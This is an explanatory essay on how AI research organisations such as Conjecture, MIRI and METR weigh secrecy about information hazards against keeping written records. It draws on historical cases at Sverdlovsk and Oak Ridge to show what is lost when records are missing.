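# Secrecy and record-keeping in AI research teams that handle dangerous information

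## What an information hazard is, and what a written record is for

People who build and test artificial intelligence sometimes learn things that could cause harm if others learned them. A researcher trying to make models safer may find a way to train them faster, and a tester may find that a model gives usable help with a pathogen. Teams usually respond by limiting who can open the files, but some have asked staff not to create the files at all. The clearest example is Conjecture, a company that works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) instructed employees to share secret project information by word of mouth where possible.

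The worry behind such rules is reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, reports that at least two of them have had AI research stolen and suggests that many similar cases never became public. But managers, boards, investigators and courts rely mostly on written records, so a team that protects its secrets by keeping none also removes most of the evidence anyone would need to judge its conduct.

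### Two meanings of "infohazard"

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". People now routinely call the information itself an infohazard, though strictly the hazard is the risk. The definition includes harm to anyone, even if the world as a whole gains. One of Bostrom's examples is a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more.

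Bostrom also distinguished hazards by what gets passed on. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A bare idea can be dangerous too, since a capable state that learns a fission bomb is possible knows where to put its effort. A subtler kind, which he called an attention hazard, arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public. AI teams take this last kind seriously. Conjecture wanted to hide even the fact that it was using a published technique for faster training. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, similarly warns its staff in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) against confirming that they *don't* have access to something, because a listener can use denials to work out the rest by elimination.

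In everyday use, "information hazard" has two meanings. The first is information that harms the person who hears it. A spoiler for a novel is a mild example. A stranger one, from Bostrom's paper, is a 1997 Japanese cartoon whose flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital. The other meaning is information that is harmless to the hearer, and may even be useful to them, but endangers everyone else if it spreads. The DNA sequence of smallpox is the standard example.

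The forum post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* argued for keeping "infohazard" for information that harms the person who learns it, and finding another word for information that is collectively destructive. The author came to like "exfohazard", and *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* uses that word. Its main example is insights into making AI more capable. One commenter on the first post replied that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in the broad sense, and that using it only for information that harms the hearer is quite uncommon.

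The difference in incentives matters more than the vocabulary. Someone whom a fact would hurt has reason not to want to hear it, but someone who could profit from it has no such reason and may not believe it's dangerous. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* is mostly about this disbelief, because a researcher who finds a colleague's fear preposterous will feel free to repeat the information the colleague considered dangerous. AI teams that write secrecy rules nearly always have this collective danger in mind, so their rules have to bind people who may privately disagree with them.

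### What a team may be holding

The sensitive material in an AI team is quite mixed.

- Methods that speed up training. Conjecture's plainest example is code that trains networks faster.
- Results of tests for dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warn that some details could help a malicious user. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts the trouble mainly in methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a system, as opposed to just testing for them. A test score may therefore be safe to share when the prompts behind it aren't.
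- Facts about unreleased models. METR restricts what a model can do, when testing will happen and which company made it. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".
- Security weaknesses. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) described a bug in its public transcript viewer that would have let an outsider reach unpublished test data. Anyone who learned of the bug before METR took the service offline could have used it. Afterwards METR could safely publish the story.
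- Complaints about colleagues or leaders. METR asks staff to flag possible lapses of confidentiality in a dedicated chat channel, and a message there may well concern a colleague. An engineer's report that a director released a model despite a failed test would be a graver example.

Not all of these items endanger the public. A release date is mostly a commercial secret, yet METR puts it in the same top tier as training processes and internal incidents. A complaint needs to be confidential mainly to protect the people it names.

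Some information is merely embarrassing, or awkward in a lawsuit. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover it, and his list includes an "embarrassment hazard" for damage to a firm's reputation. Conjecture explicitly left "PR hazards" and "reputational hazards" out of its policy, which seems right. A rough test is to ask what a hostile stranger could do with the information. A stranger who learned a training method could train a stronger model, but one who read a memo showing that the head of research skipped a safety review could only think less of that person or sue. If a document contains both kinds of material, somebody has to remove the dangerous passages before sharing the rest.

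The distinction needs protecting because the people who apply the label often benefit from it. Bostrom himself noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that among insiders "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". The problem is most serious when a complaint is about a leader, who may also decide what counts as too dangerous to write down.

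### Publishing, telling and writing down

A team can decide separately whether to publish something, whom to tell inside the organisation, and whether to write it down, but people arguing about secrecy tend to conflate these decisions.

McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave hazardous details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This only works if the developer has recorded the details in a form it can hand over. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also separates recording from publication. The company commits to documenting each evaluation's method and results consistently, and makes another promise to publish "with care taken to minimize information hazards". For publication, the reviewers wanted more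 detail on the redaction criteria, set in advance, so that less would depend on the company's discretion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows a similar arrangement in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The public report states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has seen more than they have.

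A need-to-know rule limits access to information to people whose tasks require it. METR lets only the researchers on a given evaluation see what the model writes, and it gives them a separate copy of the code that nobody else can open. The model's output and the code are both still in writing. Conversely, a company that announced a secret aloud to two hundred employees but forbade them to take notes would have poor secrecy and no written record.

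A finding that Bostrom cites shows how easily the decision to keep a record can be confused with the decision to publish it. A study of the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Fed adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts. Because the study looked at publication, it isn't enough reason to avoid keeping minutes. Members might still have held back if only a handful of people could ever read the transcript, but it would take a separate study to find out.

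### How much trace each channel leaves

A record is anything that lets a later reader establish what people knew, did or decided. The list below covers the main channels in an AI team, from those that leave the least record to those that leave the most.

1. Speech leaves only memories, unless someone takes minutes. It can still leak at the edges: METR cautions staff about poor soundproofing, and about calendar entries whose titles appear on the displays outside meeting rooms.
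2. Ephemeral messages, which an app deletes after a set time, survive for a while as text and after that perhaps as somebody's screenshot. Courts take a close interest in them when the deletions continue into a lawsuit.
3. Chat that the company keeps preserves names, times and the order of replies, along with doubts that people would never put in a formal report.
4. A document with version history preserves earlier wordings as well, so a reader can see who softened a warning and when.
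5. A code repository stores each change with its author and date. Full copies usually carry the whole history, so a person who quietly rewrites one copy leaves it at odds with the others.
6. Automatic logs pile up without anyone choosing to write: logins, database queries, calls to a model. METR feeds logs from most of its platforms into a central system that searches them for signs of intrusion.

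This ordering measures how much survives, not how much a reader can learn. A log can show that an engineer's account opened a file at two in the afternoon, but not what the engineer concluded or whether her manager listened. One signed page of minutes from a spoken meeting may be more useful to a board than a month of logs.

If a team bans messages and documents and talks instead, its training runs still produce code and logs, because AI research happens on computers. The ban mainly removes the written record of the reasoning around those runs, including any objections.

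### What people use a record for

The most mundane use of a written record is coordination. People need to know who is doing what, and a secretive team also needs to know who knows which secret. Even Conjecture, which preferred speech to writing, required a written access document for every secret project, listing who knew the secret and which parts they could mention to others. It kept this document despite calling it "a minor infosecurity hazard."

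Records also let people catch errors. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI, when testing its o3 model, changed a biology benchmark called ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed the change, later readers comparing o3's score with older ones wouldn't have known that the tests differed. In March 2026, a thief took one of METR's access keys and ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks. METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and their dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit a usage limit. METR has since widened its logging. This is one organisation's account of its own lapse, but the explanation is plausible.

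A reviewer needs to spot mistakes and also judge whether a decision was sensible given what people knew at the time, so the record has to include reasons and dissent. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. Nobody will reliably remember these details a year later. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that auditors examine how a company makes decisions, partly because this indicates how far to trust everything else the company tells them.

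But a record doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats the research record as what independent reviewers inspect and contest. Its pilot study of ten alignment papers found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, even though all ten were publicly available. With only ten papers and a single coder, the study is weak evidence about the whole field.

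Finally, a record can serve as evidence for or against the accused. METR had evidence of what attackers tried when they probed its transcript viewer, so it could report that they showed no sign of having found the bug. Records can also incriminate. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the energy and asbestos industries promoted their products as benign while their internal research contradicted them, a discrepancy outsiders can see only because the research survived.

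The same METR incident also gives a reason not to keep records. The transcript viewer's database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive material, but some sensitive transcripts had ended up in it by accident. METR believes that no attacker reached them, though there would have been no danger if the transcripts had not existed.

People hold three main views on how to balance secrecy against record-keeping. Some would keep the most dangerous matters out of writing, because any document can leak and a leak can't be undone. Others would record sensitive decisions in full, because a team without a record can't find its own mistakes or answer for them. A third group would keep the full record but let only a short, named list of people open it, reasoning that fewer readers make a leak less likely and that one complete copy is enough for an investigator.

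## The case for keeping sensitive work out of writing

Two organisations have argued for secrecy publicly and at length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results to itself. Conjecture went further in July 2022 with a rule against putting secret projects in writing. MIRI's announcement included no such rule, but MIRI argued that safety researchers often can't tell until much later which of their ideas will also make AI more powerful, which makes such a rule seem reasonable.

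### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then head of MIRI, called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. People generally expect a research non-profit to publish unless it has a reason not to.

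MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions that underlies machine learning. Engineers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections and produces systems nobody fully understands. MIRI hoped to find an alternative whose workings people could follow and whose aims they could set. But a better understanding of optimisation might help anyone who builds AI, including careless developers.

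Soares illustrated the uncertainty with interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through every step of a calculation, so the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers any faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI ought to share them as widely as it could. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An insight of that kind might speed up AI years after its publication, in a way its discoverer never imagined. Soares didn't claim to know which kind MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

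Soares conceded that the worry matters less if existing techniques are already close to human-level AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence anything. But he wasn't willing to adopt a policy that was safe only in that case. Publication also can't be undone, so waiting lets a team decide later whether to publish a result or share it with a few careful groups. Soares acknowledged that delay gives other people less time to build on the result and leads some of them to waste effort finding it again.

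His other main argument was psychological. Checking an idea for dangerous consequences takes effort, and MIRI's researchers had begun to flinch from ideas they hadn't yet checked. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everyone understood that nothing said there would be shared outside without a tedious process and everyone's active support. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. This is plausible, but the evidence is reports from people who already had the worry, including Soares, and he offers no comparison with ordinary retreats. Two years later, MIRI remarked that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of this to novelty and the fixed time limit.

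MIRI's secrecy was also partly a way to make conversation inside the organisation easier. The policy let researchers tell a colleague about an idea first and consider its dangers later, before anyone outside heard it.

Soares thought outsiders would lose little in the meantime, because the early work was too confused to help them much. He compared it to the journals of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell distilled them into a few equations. The comparison supports withholding early work from publication much better than it supports leaving it unwritten, because Faraday had filled hundreds of pages with detailed notes and diagrams, and Maxwell worked from them.

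MIRI's 2018 policy restricts the release of research but not note-taking, so a laboratory could follow it fully while keeping a complete internal record. MIRI's new research involved building software to test intuitions, and its staff wrote a lot of code, much of it in Haskell.

Soares thought secrecy would, on balance, speed up MIRI's research, but he expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have a harder time recruiting researchers and judging who was good, because it would have fewer chances to try people out on shared problems. Scientists elsewhere would get less help from MIRI and give it less feedback. Prospective donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money, and keeping secrets would take time and cause social friction. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment, and Soares wasn't much worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere. He expected MIRI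 to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

Some readers who discussed MIRI's announcement on a forum agreed. One thought the policy made sense for an organisation focused entirely on research, but was very bad for building a field. Another recognised the problem from biosecurity, where publicly discussing how to prevent an attack can give someone the idea. Others objected that the policy would shut people out. A doctoral student working on related problems expected to duplicate MIRI's insights without knowing it. Another reader worried that bright students who might join MIRI in five years would have nothing recent to learn from until then. That reader suggested that MIRI post rough scraps online once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated people would read them even in that form.

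### What became of MIRI's secret research

By December 2019 MIRI was describing its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later it gave up on the programme as its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) describes the outcome more gently, as less concrete progress than expected. Some staff left, some stayed to try to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

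Secrecy may not have caused the failure. Plenty of open research programmes fail too, and Soares was unsure whether the team had executed badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. But outsiders couldn't help him decide, because they hadn't seen the technical work. They couldn't judge it from MIRI's publications either, because MIRI kept most of its other research private and warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. The public had to take MIRI's word in 2018 that the research was promising, and again in 2020 that it had largely failed. To its credit, MIRI volunteered the bad news, which an organisation using secrecy to protect its reputation might have hidden.

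The fear about donors seems to have been exaggerated, at least for those two years. MIRI reported receiving about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. Large donors may well have seen more than the public did, but if they didn't, donors aren't much of a check on a secretive laboratory.

In January 2024, MIRI repeated the verdict on the project and announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had come to think that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It also described candid communication as a good default, but it meant candour about the danger from AI. The update doesn't mention the 2018 disclosure policy or promise to release the old research.

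### How Conjecture's policy worked

MIRI's policy restricted sharing information outside the organisation. Conjecture also restricted sharing among its own staff, and its published policy describes the procedure in some detail. Every project had one of three disclosure levels.

- **Secret:** only specific people, named on a list, could know about it.
- **Private:** members of named groups could know, for instance everyone at Conjecture and at one other laboratory. Conjecture advised staff to use this level sparingly because the boundaries were so fuzzy.
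- **Public:** anyone could know, and Conjecture assumed that it could never reverse this.

An engineer studying how a network represents language might notice a way to train it faster. She can then ask the "appointed infohazard coordinator", who knows every secret in the company, for a secret project, and the answer is yes by default. At Conjecture the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. To refuse a request, he had to show why the matter was too complicated to accept at once.

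Leahy and the project lead then discuss what the project covers, who knows about it, who should know, and what already exists in writing. The team doesn't have to destroy any existing notes or code, but it moves them to a folder or repository that only people on the list can open.

The access document lists who knows what, and must always include the coordinator. The members have to agree in writing on any facts they can share more widely, and mentioning anything else about the project to an outsider is a breach. When a private project becomes secret, people who used to work on it go on a separate list because they still know about it.

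If the engineer wants to bring in a colleague, she asks the project lead and then tells all the current members, who may object. If anyone does, the coordinator makes the final decision. Even if everyone agrees, he can veto the newcomer, though Conjecture expected him to do so only when he had private information. Opening up a project is harder. All its members and the coordinator must agree before it moves from secret to private. Before something private is published, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must consent.

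Conjecture applied the levels to whole projects rather than to single ideas. It knew this would cover some harmless material too, but people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred.

Under the policy, members of secret and private projects should also share information verbally by default and keep it out of messages and documents "when possible". The policy doesn't specify who decides what is possible.

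### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture defended its short lists with a calculation. If each person in a group keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* people do so is *p*ⁿ. For thirty people who are each 95% reliable, this is about 21%. Conjecture calculated only the thirty-person case, and the other rows below apply the same formula to smaller groups.

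| People who know | Each 99% reliable | Each 95% reliable | Each 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

The individual probabilities are hypothetical, and independence is a strong assumption. Conjecture's list of things that make people more likely to reveal a secret includes long-running projects and frightening ones, which would strain everyone on the team at once. Conjecture also thought stressed or isolated employees were more likely to talk, so it considered not assigning anyone exclusively to secret work.

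Shared pressures of this sort change the result considerably. If a team is equally likely to consist entirely of perfectly reliable people or entirely of people who are 90% reliable, each person is still 95% reliable on average, but the chance that all thirty keep the secret is about 52% instead of 21%. Conjecture's figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for any given level of average reliability. The trend they show is still right, because adding a person who might talk can't make the secret safer.

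The formula also gives every leak the same weight, so an unguarded remark to a romantic partner, which Conjecture specifically warned against, counts as much as posting the training code online.

The formula supports need-to-know, but it doesn't account for writing. Five people who write everything down get the same 77% as five people who write nothing. Extending the arithmetic to a rule against documents requires treating each document as one more thing that can leak. Suppose five people who are each 95% reliable keep a single file, which has a 95% chance of staying where it is. Their chance of keeping the secret falls from 77% to about 74%. If all five have their own copies, each with its own 5% chance of leaking, it falls to about 60%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the danger of writing depends heavily on the number of copies.

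### Why writing leaves more traces

Conjecture warned that computers record written material more often than speech, usually automatically and often without the writer knowing. This is the strongest part of its argument, because people tend to underestimate the number of copies. Conjecture's example was Google Docs, which keeps a document's editing history. If a researcher deletes a dangerous paragraph and sends the document to another laboratory, somebody there could read the paragraph in the history. Conjecture told staff to share only view-only versions, which hide the history, and only with specific people rather than anyone who has the link.

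One can take Conjecture's argument further. Someone who overhears a conversation about a training method leaves with only what they understood and can remember, perhaps the gist, while someone who obtains the file has the exact settings. A writer also can't know who will eventually read a document, whereas a speaker can usually see who is listening. Files outlast the people who knew they were dangerous, and they may pass to a new owner if the company is sold. Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, which is a reason to avoid creating records that will remain readable for that long.

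Conjecture thought that some leaks would do little harm and others a great deal, and that a team usually can't tell which in advance. If it could, it might ban writing only for the worst secrets and work normally on everything else. Since it can't, and since no one can undo a leak, the inconvenience of talking instead of typing may seem worthwhile. The rule mainly protects against accidents, because a conversation leaves no document that someone could send to the wrong person. Conjecture said that it had designed the policy to prevent accidental leaks and would deal with spies in other policies.

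Conjecture acknowledged that the inconvenience was not trivial. In the same passage it said that writing is more helpful than talk for sharing information, because a document can reach many people and is easier to take in. It regarded coordination as critical for alignment, and wanted managers to be able to check that people were doing useful work and that two teams weren't running the same project. It also thought that most ideas are valuable mainly because they contribute to other people's thinking. A team that relies on speech has to explain everything again to each new member, and the explanations will change over time.

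Conjecture accepted the risk of keeping an access document, a list of who knew each secret, because without one nobody could be sure whom they were allowed to talk to. Memory evidently wasn't reliable enough for that. It's unlikely to be more reliable about why a team went ahead with a risky experiment or who argued against it, and the access document records neither.

A list of names is far less dangerous than a description of a method, which suggests a narrower rule than the one Conjecture adopted. A team could record that it met on a certain date, decided to continue, and had one dissenter, without describing how the method works. The reasons for the decision would be harder to record safely, since they would often depend on the technical details.

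One commenter on Conjecture's post thought the company should write more. The commenter proposed a set of approved statements about what the company could do. Colleagues would check in advance what the statements revealed, and staff would rehearse them so they didn't have to improvise under questioning. The commenter admitted that the collection would be highly sensitive, but argued that it was better to store it securely and train staff with it than to leave them unprepared.

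### How much depended on the coordinator

A team that writes little down has to trust the people who remember, and at Conjecture nobody had more to remember than Leahy. He also decided whether a leak had been intentional, and Conjecture promised immediate dismissal for deliberate leaks and lenience for mistakes. Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that he could decide alone, but argued that everyone who knew the secret would see the process, so he would be risking his reputation and their trust.

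If Leahy himself came under suspicion, the next person in Conjecture's line of succession would judge the case, again in view of the members, and the company might bring in outside reviewers. Senior leaders, like anyone else, could lose their jobs for a deliberate leak.

These safeguards are only slightly better than nothing. The judge in Leahy's case would be one of his closest senior colleagues. Few members would be watching, and he would have had a veto over each of them joining. Outside review was optional, and it isn't clear who would have done it. The policy as first posted gave examples of outsiders, including Yudkowsky, whom Conjecture was considering for decisions about publication, and said it might call on the same list in disputes about leaks. The version on the company's website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), omits the names but still refers to the "Trusted Sources" listed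 earlier in the document. It also omits a promise that, after some months of trial, Conjecture would write better guidelines on what should be secret.

Preferring speech to writing makes it harder to judge fairly whether someone leaked on purpose. That judgment depends on what they said, to whom, and what they understood to be off limits. If everything was said aloud, the coordinator has only people's recollections, quite possibly including his own. An employee who made an honest mistake would have the same difficulty proving it. The access document would help her a little, because it shows which facts she was free to mention.

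Another gap is that the violation process deals only with leaks. An employee who thought a secret project was reckless could tell the project lead, the coordinator or the other members. Conjecture thoughtfully named two colleagues as confidants for anyone who didn't want to approach the leadership, but the employee couldn't tell them what the project was unless they were on its list.

Most of the commenters' complaints about Conjecture's policy were about speed. A commenter from another organisation, Lightcone, disliked the rule that every member must consent before a secret becomes private, and suggested letting one person decide or requiring a fixed number of people to block the change. In this commenter's experience, outside reviewers turn a matter of days into months, and a busy coordinator could do the same. The commenter imagined a project finishing two months late because nobody could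 quickly find out whom to consult, and proposed deadlines: the same day for a question about sharing, two days for adding a collaborator, and five working days for an initial opinion on changing a project's level. Another reader noticed that requiring unanimity makes a secret harder to open up as more people learn it, which seems backwards.

The Lightcone commenter also felt somewhat sorry for Leahy, who would be the only person with the whole picture and would have nobody to think it through with. The commenter suggested letting two people know everything. This would also help with accountability, since the second person could contradict the first, although both could still misremember a meeting if neither wrote anything down.

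Somebody else asked for a report after six months on how the policy was working, but recognized that publishing one might itself leak information. It may be too late for a full account. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, he announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The blogger gcoleman86 gives much the same account in *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*. Neither source is strong, and they don't establish what has happened to the company's files. If Conjecture does close, anything its secret teams never wrote down will survive only in the memories of the people who worked there.

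## The case for writing sensitive decisions down

When research is published, a reviewer, a rival or somebody repeating the experiment may find its mistakes. A team that keeps its work secret loses this outside check, and only its own members can catch its errors. People who favour full records think this loss matters more as the work gets more dangerous. A mistake in a harmless project wastes time, but a team that wrongly decides a model is safe may cause the harm its secrecy was meant to prevent. If the team also doesn't write down its reasoning, even a colleague with full permission to know can't go back and examine it.

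On this view, a rule against writing sensitive decisions down has four main drawbacks. Errors go uncorrected because nobody can check the reasoning, and knowledge is lost when staff leave. In a dispute, people can't prove that they raised a concern or rebut a false accusation. The people who remember the most also gain power.

### The missing logbook entry at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 the Soviet army was drying anthrax for weapons at Compound 19, a secret plant in Sverdlovsk. Alibek and Handelman (1999), in *Biohazard*, describe how a technician there took a clogged filter off an exhaust pipe one Friday and left the supervisor a note saying it needed replacing. Army rules required the supervisor to record this in the logbook for the next shift, but he didn't. The night manager checked the logbook, found nothing unusual and started the machines. A worker noticed several hours later that the filter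 was missing.

The wind carried the spores over a ceramics factory across the street, and most of its night shift died. The Soviet government later admitted to 96 cases and 66 deaths, though it blamed contaminated meat. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* puts the death toll at at least 68.

The story of the logbook is second-hand. Ken Alibek was working in Siberia in 1979 and learned what had happened from people who had been at the plant and from officers who ran the cleanup. He later became first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the agency behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to PBS Frontline, outside investigators concluded that anthrax had escaped from the military facility but couldn't determine the cause. Frontline's account of the missing filter comes from an interview with Alibek, so it doesn't corroborate him.

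If Alibek is right, the technician did write something down, but the night manager never saw it. A record has to be where the next person will look. The supervisor could also have prevented the accident by telling the night manager about the filter in person, but a logbook doesn't depend on two tired people meeting at the end of a shift. That is presumably why the army insisted on one even in a programme this secret.

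Secrecy then made the outbreak worse. By Alibek's account, the local Communist Party boss apparently knew only that something hazardous had leaked. He ordered workers to scrub trees and hose down roofs, which stirred up the settled spores and infected more people. KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to victims' families, and the authorities destroyed hospital records and pathologists' reports. The date of the leak is uncertain. Alibek gives 30 March and *Scientific American* gives 2 April, while some Western scientists prefer 3 or 4 April, based on when the first patients fell ill. Alibek suspects that the KGB changed the dates on the medical reports.

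For years outsiders had little evidence. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified American documents, recounts that the biologist Matthew Meselson doubted reports of an accidental release. There had been a release, but his caution was reasonable, because American intelligence had the reports mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing odd.

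People running similar plants also struggled to find out what had gone wrong. Alibek first heard of the accident while drinking with a visiting colonel, who then refused to explain, saying "I can't tell you if you don't already know". Within a year every senior official at Biopreparat had heard about it, but only through gossip. Alibek wanted the details so that he could prevent a similar disaster, and he later applied some of the lessons at plants under his control, which a manager who heard less gossip might not have been able to do.

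### Rules without reasons at Oak Ridge

People who follow a written instruction without knowing the reason for it can still be unable to spot a mistake. In *Los Alamos From Below*, his reminiscences of the wartime atomic bomb project, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a dangerous example at Oak Ridge, the plant that separated uranium for the bomb. The Army had not told most workers there what the uranium was for. It believed the plant was safe because a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium, and the plant would never hold that much.

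The Army had overlooked the effect of water, and nobody at Oak Ridge knew enough physics to notice. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at sustaining a chain reaction. In solution, less than a tenth of the expected amount, perhaps only a hundredth, could release enough radiation to kill the people nearby.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, found the problem by accident. He had insisted on visiting Oak Ridge, despite the Army's objections, because it kept getting its measurements of the uranium wrong. He saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution across the floor and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes.

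Los Alamos calculated how much material the plant could safely keep together and sent Feynman to explain. There he found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had also stacked boxes on both sides of the same wall. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant otherwise. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

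A verbal-by-default rule leaves later staff without the reasons for decisions. An engineer who inherits the code a year later knows what to do but not when it stops being safe, which puts her in much the same position as the workers at Oak Ridge. Their reasons were missing because the Army withheld them, though, and Feynman doesn't describe any lack of documents.

Feynman also saw by luck how useful a written design can be. When he returned to Oak Ridge some months later, two engineers showed him blueprints for a new plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. He couldn't read the symbols and was too embarrassed to say so. He pointed at a small cross, hoping to learn whether it was a valve, and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he was absolutely right. Having the whole design on paper let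 them check his question and find a real flaw.

At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group that ran long calculations on punched cards. When a card contained an error, each cycle of the calculation spread it to a few neighbouring cards. At first the group had to redo the work. Later they recalculated only about ten cards around the mistake while the other fifty kept going, then put the corrected cards back. They could do this only because the cards preserved the intermediate results.

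The Army had told these young technicians nothing about what the numbers meant. After Feynman got permission to explain, their output went from three problems in nine months to nine problems in three months. He gives the explanation most of the credit, but he had also replaced a supervisor who was neglecting the group, and the technicians had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events long after the war, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

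### Knowledge that leaves with people

Feynman made his first trip to Oak Ridge only because his colleague Bob Christie caught pneumonia. Christie's group had worked on uranium in water and Feynman's on dry powder, and Feynman had given Christie his numbers so that Christie could present everything. Feynman flew there to deliver the warning himself, with the secret papers strapped to his back.

When AI researchers change jobs, move to other teams or fall out with their employer, they take with them whatever they didn't write down. Someone who stays may remember that the team rejected a training method, but not that it did so because of a fault in the test, which a newer version of the test has since fixed.

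Conjecture's calculation about leaks supports telling as few people as possible, but when fewer people know the reason for a decision, it is likely to be lost sooner. Suppose each person who knows the reason has a 20% chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that all of them have left after three years is about 3% if five people knew, 24% if two did, and 49% if only one did.

The 20% figure is invented, and the calculation is probably too optimistic. It assumes that people leave independently, though whole teams sometimes leave together, and that those who stay remember correctly. A written copy lets a team keep the list short without depending so heavily on who stays, but it is one more thing that might leak.

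### When people remember it differently

Suppose an engineer tells her director that a safety test is unsound. The director releases the model anyway, it does harm, and he says she never warned him. Whistleblower laws may protect her from dismissal, but they don't give a board a way to know which of them is right. An honest director has the same problem if an engineer invents a warning afterwards.

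A less dramatic dispute of this kind followed Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced its disclosure policy. CFAR, a closely connected organisation, ran workshops on reasoning. Taylor recalled that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner, and that she learned almost nothing about the secret projects. She said researchers weren't allowed to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they had to ask an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

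The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy found this the most worrying part of Taylor's account, though she accepted that an organisation might reasonably keep some secrets from some employees. MIRI's defenders pointed out that people who do classified government work follow similar rules. Still, MIRI could have let researchers say that they had a secret project without saying what it was, as Conjecture later did with its staff.

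Taylor also described a psychiatric crisis in late 2017, which she attributed partly to the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that she blamed the wrong people, and their readers never settled the matter. Her description of the secrecy rules doesn't depend on who was right.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misconstrued in places. She had written that he often said "we" must use nanotechnology to create a human emulation, a working copy of a person's mind. Soares said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, and by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He recalled trying to clear this up when they first discussed it. He could refer to something he had written at the time about how much confidence he placed in such plans, but he had only his memory of the conversation itself.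 Taylor added a link in her post to his reply.

In the discussion under Taylor's follow-up post, Soares wasn't entirely sure he had identified the conversations she meant. Taylor remembered hearing at a meeting about a policy that came from leadership, and she remembered contesting it, but she acknowledged that "not everyone remembers this policy". One critic had come to assume that any summary of hers probably misrepresented the speaker unless she quoted the exact words. Taylor answered that nobody remembers events from years earlier perfectly, and admitted that she had got a fact wrong elsewhere.

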